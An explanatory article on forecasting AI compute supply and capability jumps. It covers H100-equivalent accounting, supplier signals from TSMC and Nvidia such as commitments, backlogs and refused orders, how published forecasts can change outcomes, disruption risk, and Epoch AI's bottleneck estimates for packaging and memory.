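# Forecasting AI compute supply and capability jumps, and what publishing the forecasts changes

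## What is being forecast, and what publication changes

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Forecasts of compute supply predict how much of it the leading developers will have at a later date. Forecasts of capability predict what AI systems will be able to do. Some cover capability jumps, which are advances clearly larger than the earlier trend on the same measure would give. Chipmakers, investors, AI laboratories and governments read both kinds of forecast and act on them, so publishing a forecast can help bring about or prevent what it describes.

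The two subjects are linked because compute is one of the main inputs to capability. Developers need it for training, which sets a model's parameters from data, for inference, which means running the finished model for users, and, in large amounts, for research. Denain and Wu point out that the final training run, which produces the named model, comes after a long exploration in which a company pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that it never releases. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference for about a billion users. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that compiles data on AI trends, and much of the public data on compute comes from it.) A laboratory with more compute can try more ideas, train larger models and serve more paying customers, but it does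 not automatically have the best model.

### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips but owns no chip factories. A foundry, usually TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), builds the circuits on a logic wafer, a 12-inch silicon disc that yields dozens of usable dies, the parts that compute. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. TSMC then joins the die and memory on a thin silicon wiring layer, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron handle the last steps of assembly and testing, according to Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026.

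All this takes months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates assumes that the foundry finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that the die and memory enter packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Most chips sold in one quarter therefore use packaging capacity from the previous quarter.

After a chip is sold, the buyer still has to install it in a server, and the server in a data centre with cooling, networking and a power supply, before it can run. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, put the time between delivery and first revenue at about three months in May 2025 and at "within weeks" late that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated maximum power of its chips, because servers,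 networking and the building itself also use electricity.

A shortage at any one of these steps can hold back the rest. The bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how many finished chips, or how much running compute, the industry can supply. It changes over time. Epoch AI places it in packaging in late 2024 and in memory from 2025.

### Flow, stock and share

Because AI chips differ widely in performance, forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These figures are based on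 chip specifications, and performance in use can differ.

Three quantities in this unit are easy to confuse. The flow is the compute that the industry produces or sells in a year. The stock is all the compute accumulated so far. A laboratory's share is the part of the stock that it can use. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives both the flow and the stock. Dean wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, so the figures for 2025 onwards were predictions.

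| Millions of H100e (Dean) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced in the year | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Cumulative stock | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

On these figures, chips made in 2027 would be 60% of all the AI compute in existence at the end of that year. When growth is this fast, most of the stock is new, so an error in the latest year's production carries over almost in full to the total. Installation delays matter for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

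The amount of compute a single laboratory can use is harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares it with Google's cloud customers and with services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100e and DeepMind 1.58 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. OpenAI's figure is between 10% and 15% of the compute then running worldwide.

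A laboratory's compute can also grow much faster than the world's, as long as its share can still rise. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow about 40-fold by December 2027, with a factor of ten coming from growth in the global stock and a factor of four from the company's share rising from roughly 5% to 20%. Such a forecast can be wrong about either factor, and checking only their product will not show which.

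### Estimates, forecasts, projections, scenarios and targets

Writers on compute use these words loosely. Dean uses "estimate", "project" and "expect" for the growth of the same stock, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists "goal", "plan", "estimate", "project" and "predict" together as words that mark forward-looking statements. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the five kinds of statement fail in different ways.

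An estimate concerns the present or the past, but it can still be quite uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI has counted its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure of 1.74 million H100e starts from OpenAI's statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia had been selling and the power each draws in a server. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave 1.64 million. It is reassuring that the two results are close, but both depend on what OpenAI disclosed or the press reported about it.

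A forecast is a claim about what will happen that its author stands behind, such as Dean's figure of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. A projection extends a trend by a stated rule without claiming that the trend will hold. For instance, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their joint share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. It shows that the two companies cannot outgrow the industry for long.

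A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, with or without giving a probability. Dean says that the later parts of his supplement depend far more than the earlier ones on the rapid progress that AI 2027 describes. In those later parts, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If AI progress turns out slower, the calculation could still be sound, because it was conditional on rapid progress.

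A target is what somebody intends to achieve. For example, Amazon and Anthropic aim to bring a gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online in 2026. If they missed that target, it would be because they failed to carry out the plan or changed their minds, and not necessarily because anyone's prediction was wrong.

A capacity plan can fit more than one of these categories. When Dean wrote, TSMC had announced that it would expand its advanced packaging about 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and it expected demand for AI chips to grow by 50% a year. The plan is a target because it is what TSMC means to build. It is also a forecast, from the company best placed to make one. And it can be read as a scenario, because TSMC would presumably build more or less if demand grew faster or slower than 50% a year. Dean treated the plan as a forecast and thought it too low. TSMC had expanded about 2.5-fold in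 2024, so he estimated that raw capacity would grow about twofold a year.

How well the plan matches actual capacity depends on whether it is read as a forecast, a target or a scenario. According to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The midpoints imply growth of about 1.9 times, so the plan was too low as a forecast for 2025, but if it was a target, TSMC was ahead of it. The analysts' range for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000, which would bring average growth over the two years back to about 1.6 times a year. If the plan was a scenario, it cannot be checked against any of these numbers until somebody establishes how fast demand grew.

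### Probabilities and scores

Many forecasts come with a probability. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the global stock will pass 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. One outcome cannot show whether 70% was right, but a long record can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and her 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Calibration alone shows little skill, because someone who always quotes the historical average can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others.

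The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.25 if she reports 0.9 to look more decisive.

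### Private and public forecasts

The proviso that a forecast does not affect the outcome holds for an eclipse but often fails for an economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. In this sense, a forecast is private if the people who could act on it do not know about it, and public if they do. A public forecast that influences the outcome is called performative.

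Publishing a forecast can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, so the road is less likely to be empty.

Publishing a forecast of a chip shortage can both worsen the shortage and prompt chipmakers to end it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chipmakers can supply 10 million H100e next year and buyers will want 11 million. If an analyst forecasts this shortage of 1 million but keeps it private, the forecast doesn't affect the market. If she publishes it, buyers who fear missing out on chips may bring forward orders for 2 million H100e from the following year, raising the shortage to 3 million. If chipmakers respond by adding 3 million H100e of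 output in time, the shortage disappears. If their new production lines open a year late, there may be a surplus, because buyers who ordered ahead will need fewer chips than usual that year.

Buyers and makers behave in these ways when they expect scarcity. Nvidia says that in periods of growth it may place non-cancellable orders earlier than its usual lead times require, pay premiums, or put down deposits to secure supply. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Neither example shows that a published forecast prompted the behavior, because a company with a long queue of unfilled orders can see a shortage coming on its own.

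The invented case also shows why an ordinary record of hits and misses may mislead. If the shortage vanishes because chipmakers heeded the warning, the analyst looks wrong, although she read the market correctly at the time. If early orders triple the shortage, she looks too cautious, although her forecast may have caused part of the error. An assessment of compute and capability forecasts therefore has to cover both how accurate they were and whether publishing them changed what chipmakers, laboratories and governments did. Where it did, the assessment also has to address how to judge a forecaster who influenced the result.

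## What suppliers' orders, plans and warnings reveal

People outside the industry cannot count the chips leaving a factory, so forecasters start from what companies disclose. A supplier signal is an observable fact about a supplier, such as an order, a spending plan or a warning to investors, that a forecaster uses to predict later supply. Companies usually publish these facts for investors and customers, and can often benefit from how readers interpret them.

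| Signal | What it measures | How far ahead it helps | Who gains from stating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending and capacity guidance | Plant the supplier means to add | One to three years | The supplier, by reassuring customers who might try a rival |
| Purchase commitments | Parts and capacity a company has contracted to buy | Up to about three years | The buyer, by showing investors it can meet demand |
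| Order backlog | Orders accepted but not delivered | Months to many years | The seller, whose future revenue looks secure |
| Delivery times | The wait between order and delivery | As long as the wait | The seller, since a queue encourages early orders |
| Inventories | Parts and finished goods on hand | One or two quarters | Hardly anyone, as the figure is a routine balance-sheet item |
| Contract prices | What buyers pay for assured supply | The length of the contract | The seller, in its next negotiation |
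| "Sold out" statements | Whether any output is still free | The period already booked | The seller, again in negotiation |
| Refused orders | Requests above what the supplier will allocate | Until new capacity opens | The supplier, or a customer pressing it to expand |
| Risk factors in filings | Dangers the company thinks investors should know about | No fixed date | The company, if investors later sue |

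The ranges and motives in the table are rough judgements. Each of the nine entries can mislead, and most have examples of this from 2025 and 2026.

### Plans, commitments, backlogs and inventories

In October 2026 TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year from slightly over 40% to 44% but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The unchanged budget doesn't necessarily signal doubt about demand, because a new plant takes years to produce anything. On the same call TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, one of its most advanced generations. Volume production there will start in the first half of 2028, according to a Chinese report of the call (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Sales in 2026 therefore come mostly from plants that TSMC paid for earlier, and the 2026 budget matters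 more for sales in 2027 and 2028.

TSMC may not spend as much as it budgeted, either. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that the company had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September. To reach its budgeted range, it would need to spend $19–23 billion in the last quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the quarter before. The spending is also not all for AI, as smartphone chips still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue.

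Purchase commitments look firmer because they are contracts. Nvidia's commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion between April and July 2026, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By late October they stood at $390 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). (Vera Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems.) Nvidia breaks the total down by fiscal year, which makes it tempting to use as a schedule of future output:

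| Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments, $ billion | Rest of fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of July 2026 | 92 | 87 | 88 | 12 | 279 |
| As of October 2026 | 69 | 203 | 92 | 26 | 390 |

The $87 billion reported in July for Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which begins early in 2027, covers only the purchases Nvidia had signed by then, so it is a floor. Anyone who took it as the year's total would have been too low by more than half within three months. The figure also combines quantity and price. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies by SEC-API.io, a vendor of data from company filings, reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58–63% in the second, roughly tripling the price. HBM sells under separate contracts, and Nvidia did not publish quantities,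 so it is hard to tell how much of the jump comes from extra memory rather than higher prices.

A supplier's commitment to buy parts also doesn't guarantee that it will sell the chips. In its quarterly report filed in August, Nvidia (2026) describes an earlier $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase obligations on the H20, a chip it had been selling to China. Nvidia had already committed to buying the parts when the US government began requiring an export licence in April 2025, and it then lost the market for the chip.

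Expected orders may also never arrive. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in China that quarter, according to Motley Fool's transcript (2025). She blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. An order backlog is a safer basis for forecasts because customers have signed contracts, but it can be a poor guide to when the revenue will arrive. The cloud company Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue in mid-2026, of which 12%, or about $77 billion, was expected to become revenue within a year, according to the SEC-API.io survey. Companies also choose when to publish a backlog. The same survey reports, without giving a reason, that Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, stopped disclosing its backlog after the end of 2025, when it stood at a record $15 billion.

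Inventory figures, by contrast, are reliable but hard to interpret. Nvidia's stock of parts and finished goods rose 22% in the quarter to July 2026, from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion. In many industries, such a rise would suggest weak demand. Nvidia attributed it to preparations for Vera Rubin, and nearly $20 billion of revenue from the new systems in the following quarter confirmed this.

### Delivery times, prices and full order books

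Signals of scarcity are harder to interpret than signals of quantity, because they depend on how buyers behave as well as on what factories can make. When delivery times lengthen, some customers order the same parts from several suppliers, so order backlogs overstate real demand until deliveries speed up and customers start cancelling the duplicates. Stacy Rasgon, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein, describes this in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. He thinks chip companies in practice cannot see true demand at all, because they are at the far end of the supply chain from final users. That is presumably an exaggeration, given how much the largest buyers now contract years ahead, but it is a good reason not to treat a chipmaker's account of demand as a measurement.

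Prices avoid some of this, since a buyer who pays more shows that he values the goods. But they are still a poor guide to volume. Rasgon estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so when memory makers switch wafers to HBM, the price of ordinary memory rises. That price might double partly because manufacturers are making more memory for AI, yet a forecaster could take the increase as a sign that AI chips are about to become scarcer.

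AI chip prices can mislead in the other direction. Nvidia does not usually change its prices in response to short-term changes in cost. In late 2026, during a severe memory shortage, it was absorbing higher component costs on existing orders, so its prices on those orders barely moved. It planned new prices for fiscal 2028.

A "sold out" statement gives neither a price nor a quantity. TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was fully booked through 2026–2027, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). That is useful to a customer looking for a place in the queue, but a forecaster can infer only that TSMC will probably sell everything it makes, not how much that will be. For example, Nvidia forecast in August 2026 that its revenue would grow by 70% in fiscal 2028 and called this supply constrained, as Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports.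 Three months later it raised the forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

Suppliers also tend to name their own product as the bottleneck. On TSMC's January 2026 call, management said the main limit on AI was TSMC's wafers rather than electricity, according to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packaging as "so tight that now it's limiting my customers' growth", as quoted in the SEC-API.io survey. An executive at TeraWulf, which leases out sites with a power supply, named electricity. Each could have been right about his own customers, but a supplier can charge more when its product is the scarcest input. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites unnamed supply-chain sources who took TSMC's October call mainly as an assertion of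 bargaining power.

### TSMC's refused orders

The best-known signal of 2026 came in January, when The Information's *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* (2026) reported that TSMC had told Nvidia and Broadcom it could not provide all the extra production capacity they had asked for. The report cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the discussions. Broadcom places the manufacturing orders for Google's TPU chips.

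The shortage is well established. Wei told reporters in November 2025 that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had come to Taiwan to ask for more chips, and Huang, standing beside him, agreed. *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026) notes that TSMC also acknowledged that its higher capital spending would not satisfy demand. The refusals, however, rest on two anonymous accounts, and no figures have come out for how much either company requested or received.

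The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Maruccia, in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, wrote that TSMC "had to say 'no'" to both customers, not just that it couldn't give them everything they wanted. He also reported that Wei told investors TSMC's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. But customers who expect to receive a fraction of what they request have a reason to request more, so that figure probably overstates the shortage.

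The refusals showed that Nvidia would have bought more if it could, so they are evidence of a gap between supply and demand, but hardly any evidence of the level of supply. They gave forecasters no reason to predict that Nvidia would stop growing. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, $96.2 billion in the next and $115.8 billion in the one after that, more than double the figure of a year earlier. Maruccia did report one detail that helps with timing, which is that the plants TSMC was counting on for relief, in Japan and Arizona, would not open before 2027.

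Refusals may be more useful for forecasting who gets the chips, because capacity that one customer doesn't get usually goes to another. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported in September, again from unnamed supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity but that Amazon's chip designers had recently gained more of it. If so, laboratories that rely on Amazon's chips stood to gain compute even if the world's total stayed the same.

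### Earnings calls and risk factors

A company can disclose a shortage on an earnings call, where executives discuss quarterly results with analysts, or in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings include management's discussion of the business and a list of risk factors, which are risks to investors. In the SEC-API.io survey, 30 of the 42 companies named a supply or capacity constraint on a call or in a filing, but only five (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Dell and HPE) did so in a filing. The survey gives written statements more weight because risk factors must pass legal review, unlike answers on a call.

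This is partly right, but the survey blurs the distinction between a risk factor and the rest of a filing. In one place it describes the five as having named the constraint in a risk factor, and in another as having named it in "the filing itself". In Nvidia's August filing, the sentence that the survey quotes, that Nvidia is "currently experiencing certain supply constraints", comes from management's discussion. It describes the present, and Nvidia would be in trouble if it were false. One of the risk factors that Nvidia added that quarter covers the opposite danger, that Nvidia may be unable to reduce its supply commitments if demand turns out lower than expected.

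Risk factors describe what might happen, and a company faces more legal risk from investors if it leaves out a danger than if it lists too many, so the lists are long and change slowly. Nvidia's quarterly report prints only the risk factors with material changes and refers readers to its annual report for the rest. Wording repeated from year to year provides almost no new information, but new wording can. In 2026, AMD's risk factors described an industry-wide memory shortage, which the survey found in no competitor's risk factors from 2023 to 2025. Micron, however, had already warned by about the end of 2025 that memory could stay tight beyond 2026.

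Earnings calls are quicker and more specific than filings. The August filing neither names a component nor quantifies Nvidia's supply constraints. On the call the same day, according to the survey, Huang said supply would allow 70% growth, compared with demand growth of roughly 100%. Those figures are far more useful to a forecaster, but also far more flattering to Nvidia. Nvidia opened its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) by warning that results could differ materially from its forward-looking statements and referring listeners to its filings for the risks. It seems sensible to take numbers from the call and use the filing to check whether the company will put the same claim in writing.

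### Whether the signals predict deliveries

The natural test would be to compare each signal, as it stood on the day it appeared, with the number of AI chips delivered one, two or three years later. The SEC-API.io survey grades how tight each company's market is but does not compare its grades with later deliveries, and the company statements and trade reports described above include no such comparison either. No known study makes one, so assessments of how reliable most of these signals are, including the assessments in this section, rest on judgement.

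Short-term revenue guidance comes closest to being an exception, because the result arrives within three months. Nvidia forecast revenue of $91 billion for the quarter to July 2026 and reported $96.2 billion. It then forecast $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, and reported $115.8 billion. TSMC forecast between $44.6 billion and $45.8 billion for its third quarter and reported $46.7 billion. All three results exceeded the company's forecast, in a year when both companies said they were short of capacity.

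Three results are a tiny sample, but their direction is what one would expect, because investors punish a miss more than they reward caution. Samsung's shares fell in October 2026 after it forecast a rise of more than 780% in quarterly operating profit, because investors had hoped for more, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Forecasters can correct for a steady bias of this kind, but they can't easily correct for changes in prices and in which products a company sells. Because revenue depends on both, an accurate revenue forecast could still be wrong about how many chips the company sells.

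### A tight market and a stopped one

Everything so far concerns a tight market, in which factories run at full output and buyers want more. Supplier signals are of very little use for predicting disruption, a separate risk in which output stops or cannot reach buyers, because an event such as an earthquake can hit a company even when its order book is strong.

The risk is high because few suppliers make the essential parts. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, told AFP in October 2026 that "every leading AI chip still runs through" TSMC's factories. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, where an earthquake, a blockade or a long power failure could halt both chipmaking and packaging. TSMC's plans for the next few years include 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, according to 张, so the concentration will decline slowly if at all.

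Three companies make HBM, and all three are sold out, according to the SEC-API.io survey. If one stopped production, the other two would have no spare output to replace it, so tight supply would make a disruption worse.

Export controls disrupt supply by cutting off some buyers while the factories keep running, and they are hard to foresee from what suppliers publish. After requiring licences in April 2025, the US government granted Nvidia licences to sell some H20 chips in China from August, but the Chinese government then restricted purchases. Much the same happened in 2026 with the more powerful H200. By the quarter to July 2026, licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Failing to foresee such restrictions might only slightly affect a forecast of world chip production, but could make a forecast of Chinese laboratories' compute wrong by a large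 factor.

An example with invented numbers shows why disruption needs separate treatment. Suppose one supplier makes 60% of the world's AI chips and has a 5% chance each year of a stoppage that halts its production for six months. If the stoppage happens, the industry loses 0.60 × 0.5 = 30% of a year's output, but the expected annual loss is only 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%.

In 19 years out of 20 the loss from a stoppage is zero, and in the remaining year it is 30%. A forecaster might reasonably lower her forecast by the average, 1.5%, but that figure does not match the loss in any actual year. A 90% interval does not help much either, because it leaves out the lowest 5% of outcomes, which include the stoppage. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one stoppage is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

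The expected loss also doesn't show how concentrated the industry is. If two suppliers in different countries replaced the single supplier, each making 30% of the chips and facing an independent 5% risk, the expected loss would still be 1.5%. But the chance of losing 30% of a year's output would fall from 5% to 0.25%, with a 9.5% chance of losing 15%. If both suppliers were instead on the same island and the same event would stop both, the risk would be the same as with one supplier.

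Rapid growth makes a badly timed stoppage more damaging. Dean forecasts that the industry will make 60 million H100e in 2027 and end the year with a stock of 100 million. Losing 30% of that year's output would remove 18 million H100e and leave a stock of 82 million. This assumes that nobody holds spare chips, that other suppliers cannot produce more and that the stopped factories restart at full speed. Spare chips and extra output elsewhere would reduce the loss, and a slow restart would increase it. A published forecast is therefore more informative if it gives the supply expected without a stoppage separately from the probability and size of a stoppage.

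## Estimating future compute from the chip supply chain

An order book or a capacity plan describes one supplier. To forecast how much compute the whole industry can deliver, analysts combine many such facts in a bottleneck model, which works out how many chips each input would allow and takes the smallest answer. Let L, M and P be the logic wafers, HBM and packaging capacity available for AI chips in a year, and l, m and p the amounts that one chip needs. Then:

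finished chips = min(L/l, M/m, P/p)

Chips also need electricity before they can run, so the power capacity of data centres sets a fourth limit on running compute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that next year there are enough logic wafers for 20 million chips, enough HBM for 12 million and enough packaging for 10 million. The industry makes 10 million chips. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, output rises by only 2 million, because HBM is now the scarcest input. If data centres have power for just 9 million chips, the extra packaging does not increase the compute in operation, and 3 million finished chips sit idle.

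The supply of wafers and memory available for AI chips can change, and so can the amount each chip needs. AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for wafers. Each chip generation also tends to need more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while its B300, released in 2025, has 288. The same supply of HBM is therefore enough for fewer chips, although each one is more powerful.

### Counting chips and components

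Epoch AI used this kind of model to estimate how much of each component the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consumed in 2025. A forecast follows the same steps but uses planned capacity instead of actual capacity.

The first step is to count chips, which is difficult because companies report revenue rather than unit sales. Nvidia earned $111.0 billion from AI compute, excluding networking equipment, between February and October 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, using executives' comments about the sales mix, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. For the B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it estimates a price of $33,000–42,000, so $10 billion of B200 revenue would mean about 240,000 to 300,000 chips.

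Nvidia has provided one good check on this method. Huang disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, which was 7.5% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was 15% too low. Its total chip count was only 2% too low. The total was about 7% too low in H100e, because the model undercounted Blackwells and each Blackwell performs roughly 2.5 times as many operations as an H100.

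The second step converts the number of chips into the components needed to make them. In an invented example, each logic wafer holds 30 dies, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of chips survive packaging. Making a million chips then takes 1,000,000 ÷ (30 × 0.70 × 0.95), or about 50,000 logic wafers. If 16 chips fit on a packaging wafer, it also takes 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.95), or about 66,000 packaging wafers. If each chip uses 192 gigabytes of HBM at $15 a gigabyte, the memory costs 1,000,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.95, or about $3 billion. The 95% appears in all three calculations because a failed package usually ruins the die and the memory inside it.

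Sales figures alone would miss chips that used components but never reached a customer. Nvidia wrote off an estimated 600,000–700,000 H20s after the export restrictions of April 2025, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. Epoch AI counts these chips in the quarters when Nvidia probably made them.

The third step is to estimate the total supply of each component, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot. TSMC publishes its revenue for each manufacturing process, so Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated wafer price to get the number of wafers. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3-nanometre revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated 385,000. For HBM, Epoch AI starts from Micron's statements that the world market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and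 $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so those estimates rely on weaker evidence from trade publications and analysts.

Epoch AI also has to match each chip to the time when it used its components. It now uses the lags described earlier, ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging, but it first assumed 16 weeks for logic. Most of the change comes from redefining the logic lag, which now starts when TSMC finishes a wafer and books the revenue. This is also when the wafer enters the supply figures.

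Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain number a low, a likely and a high value, and has a computer repeatedly draw a random value for each. Each round of draws produces one possible set of results, and Epoch AI reports the median and the middle 90% range across all rounds.

Epoch AI's simulation draws each number independently, so its published ranges probably understate the true uncertainty. If analysts overestimate the prices of several chips for the same reason, the errors add up, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. The simulation also cannot test assumptions that stay fixed in every round, such as that packaging capacity grows smoothly through the year.

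### Rebuilding the packaging estimate

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity for chips sold in 2025 was 580,000–625,000 wafers. Anyone can roughly reproduce this estimate from reported monthly capacities of 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

With an eight-week lag, chips sold in 2025 went through packaging between about November 2024 and October 2025. If capacity grew in a straight line between the midpoints of the year-end figures, the calculation is:

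| Period | Average capacity (wafers a month) | Months | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | 35,600 | 2 | 71,000 |
| January–October 2025 | 51,000 | 10 | 510,000 |
| Whole window | 48,500 | 12 | about 580,000 |

The reported capacities give a total of about 540,000 wafers taking the low end of each, and about 620,000 taking the high end. Epoch AI's range is in the upper half of that span. This may be because Epoch AI counted each month at its month-end capacity instead of its average, which would raise the middle estimate to nearly 600,000.

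Without the lag, the same calculation for calendar 2025 gives 645,000 wafers. When capacity doubles in a year, moving the window by two months changes the estimate by 10%, as much as the uncertainty in the reported capacities.

Epoch AI first calculated that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Its revised method gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for wafers. Other analysts get similar results. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. This agreement is somewhat less impressive because Epoch AI took some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce, two of the publishers whose estimates it compared its results with.

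### From packaging to memory

The quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving.

| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC added capacity. HBM supply tightened because new chips such as the B300 needed far more memory, and because in December 2024 the United States restricted HBM exports to China, which had been a large buyer. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the restrictions took effect, and Samsung alone exported an estimated 7 million stacks to them that month. The share of world HBM supply not used by the four designers fell from 36% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025.

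The four designers increased their HBM spending 2.6-fold, from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while the whole market less than doubled. Their spending outgrew the market because their share of it rose, and at 97% that share can hardly rise further. A forecast that extended their 2025 growth would therefore include a gain in share that can't be repeated.

These shares are an imperfect guide to which input is scarce. When four companies use 99% of something, they are almost certainly short of it. But a low share does not show that there is spare supply, because other customers may be using the rest. Epoch AI notes that advanced logic lines were heavily used in 2024 and 2025, even though AI chips took only about a tenth of their output. It regards logic as a softer constraint in those years because AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for existing capacity, without waiting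 for TSMC to build new factories.

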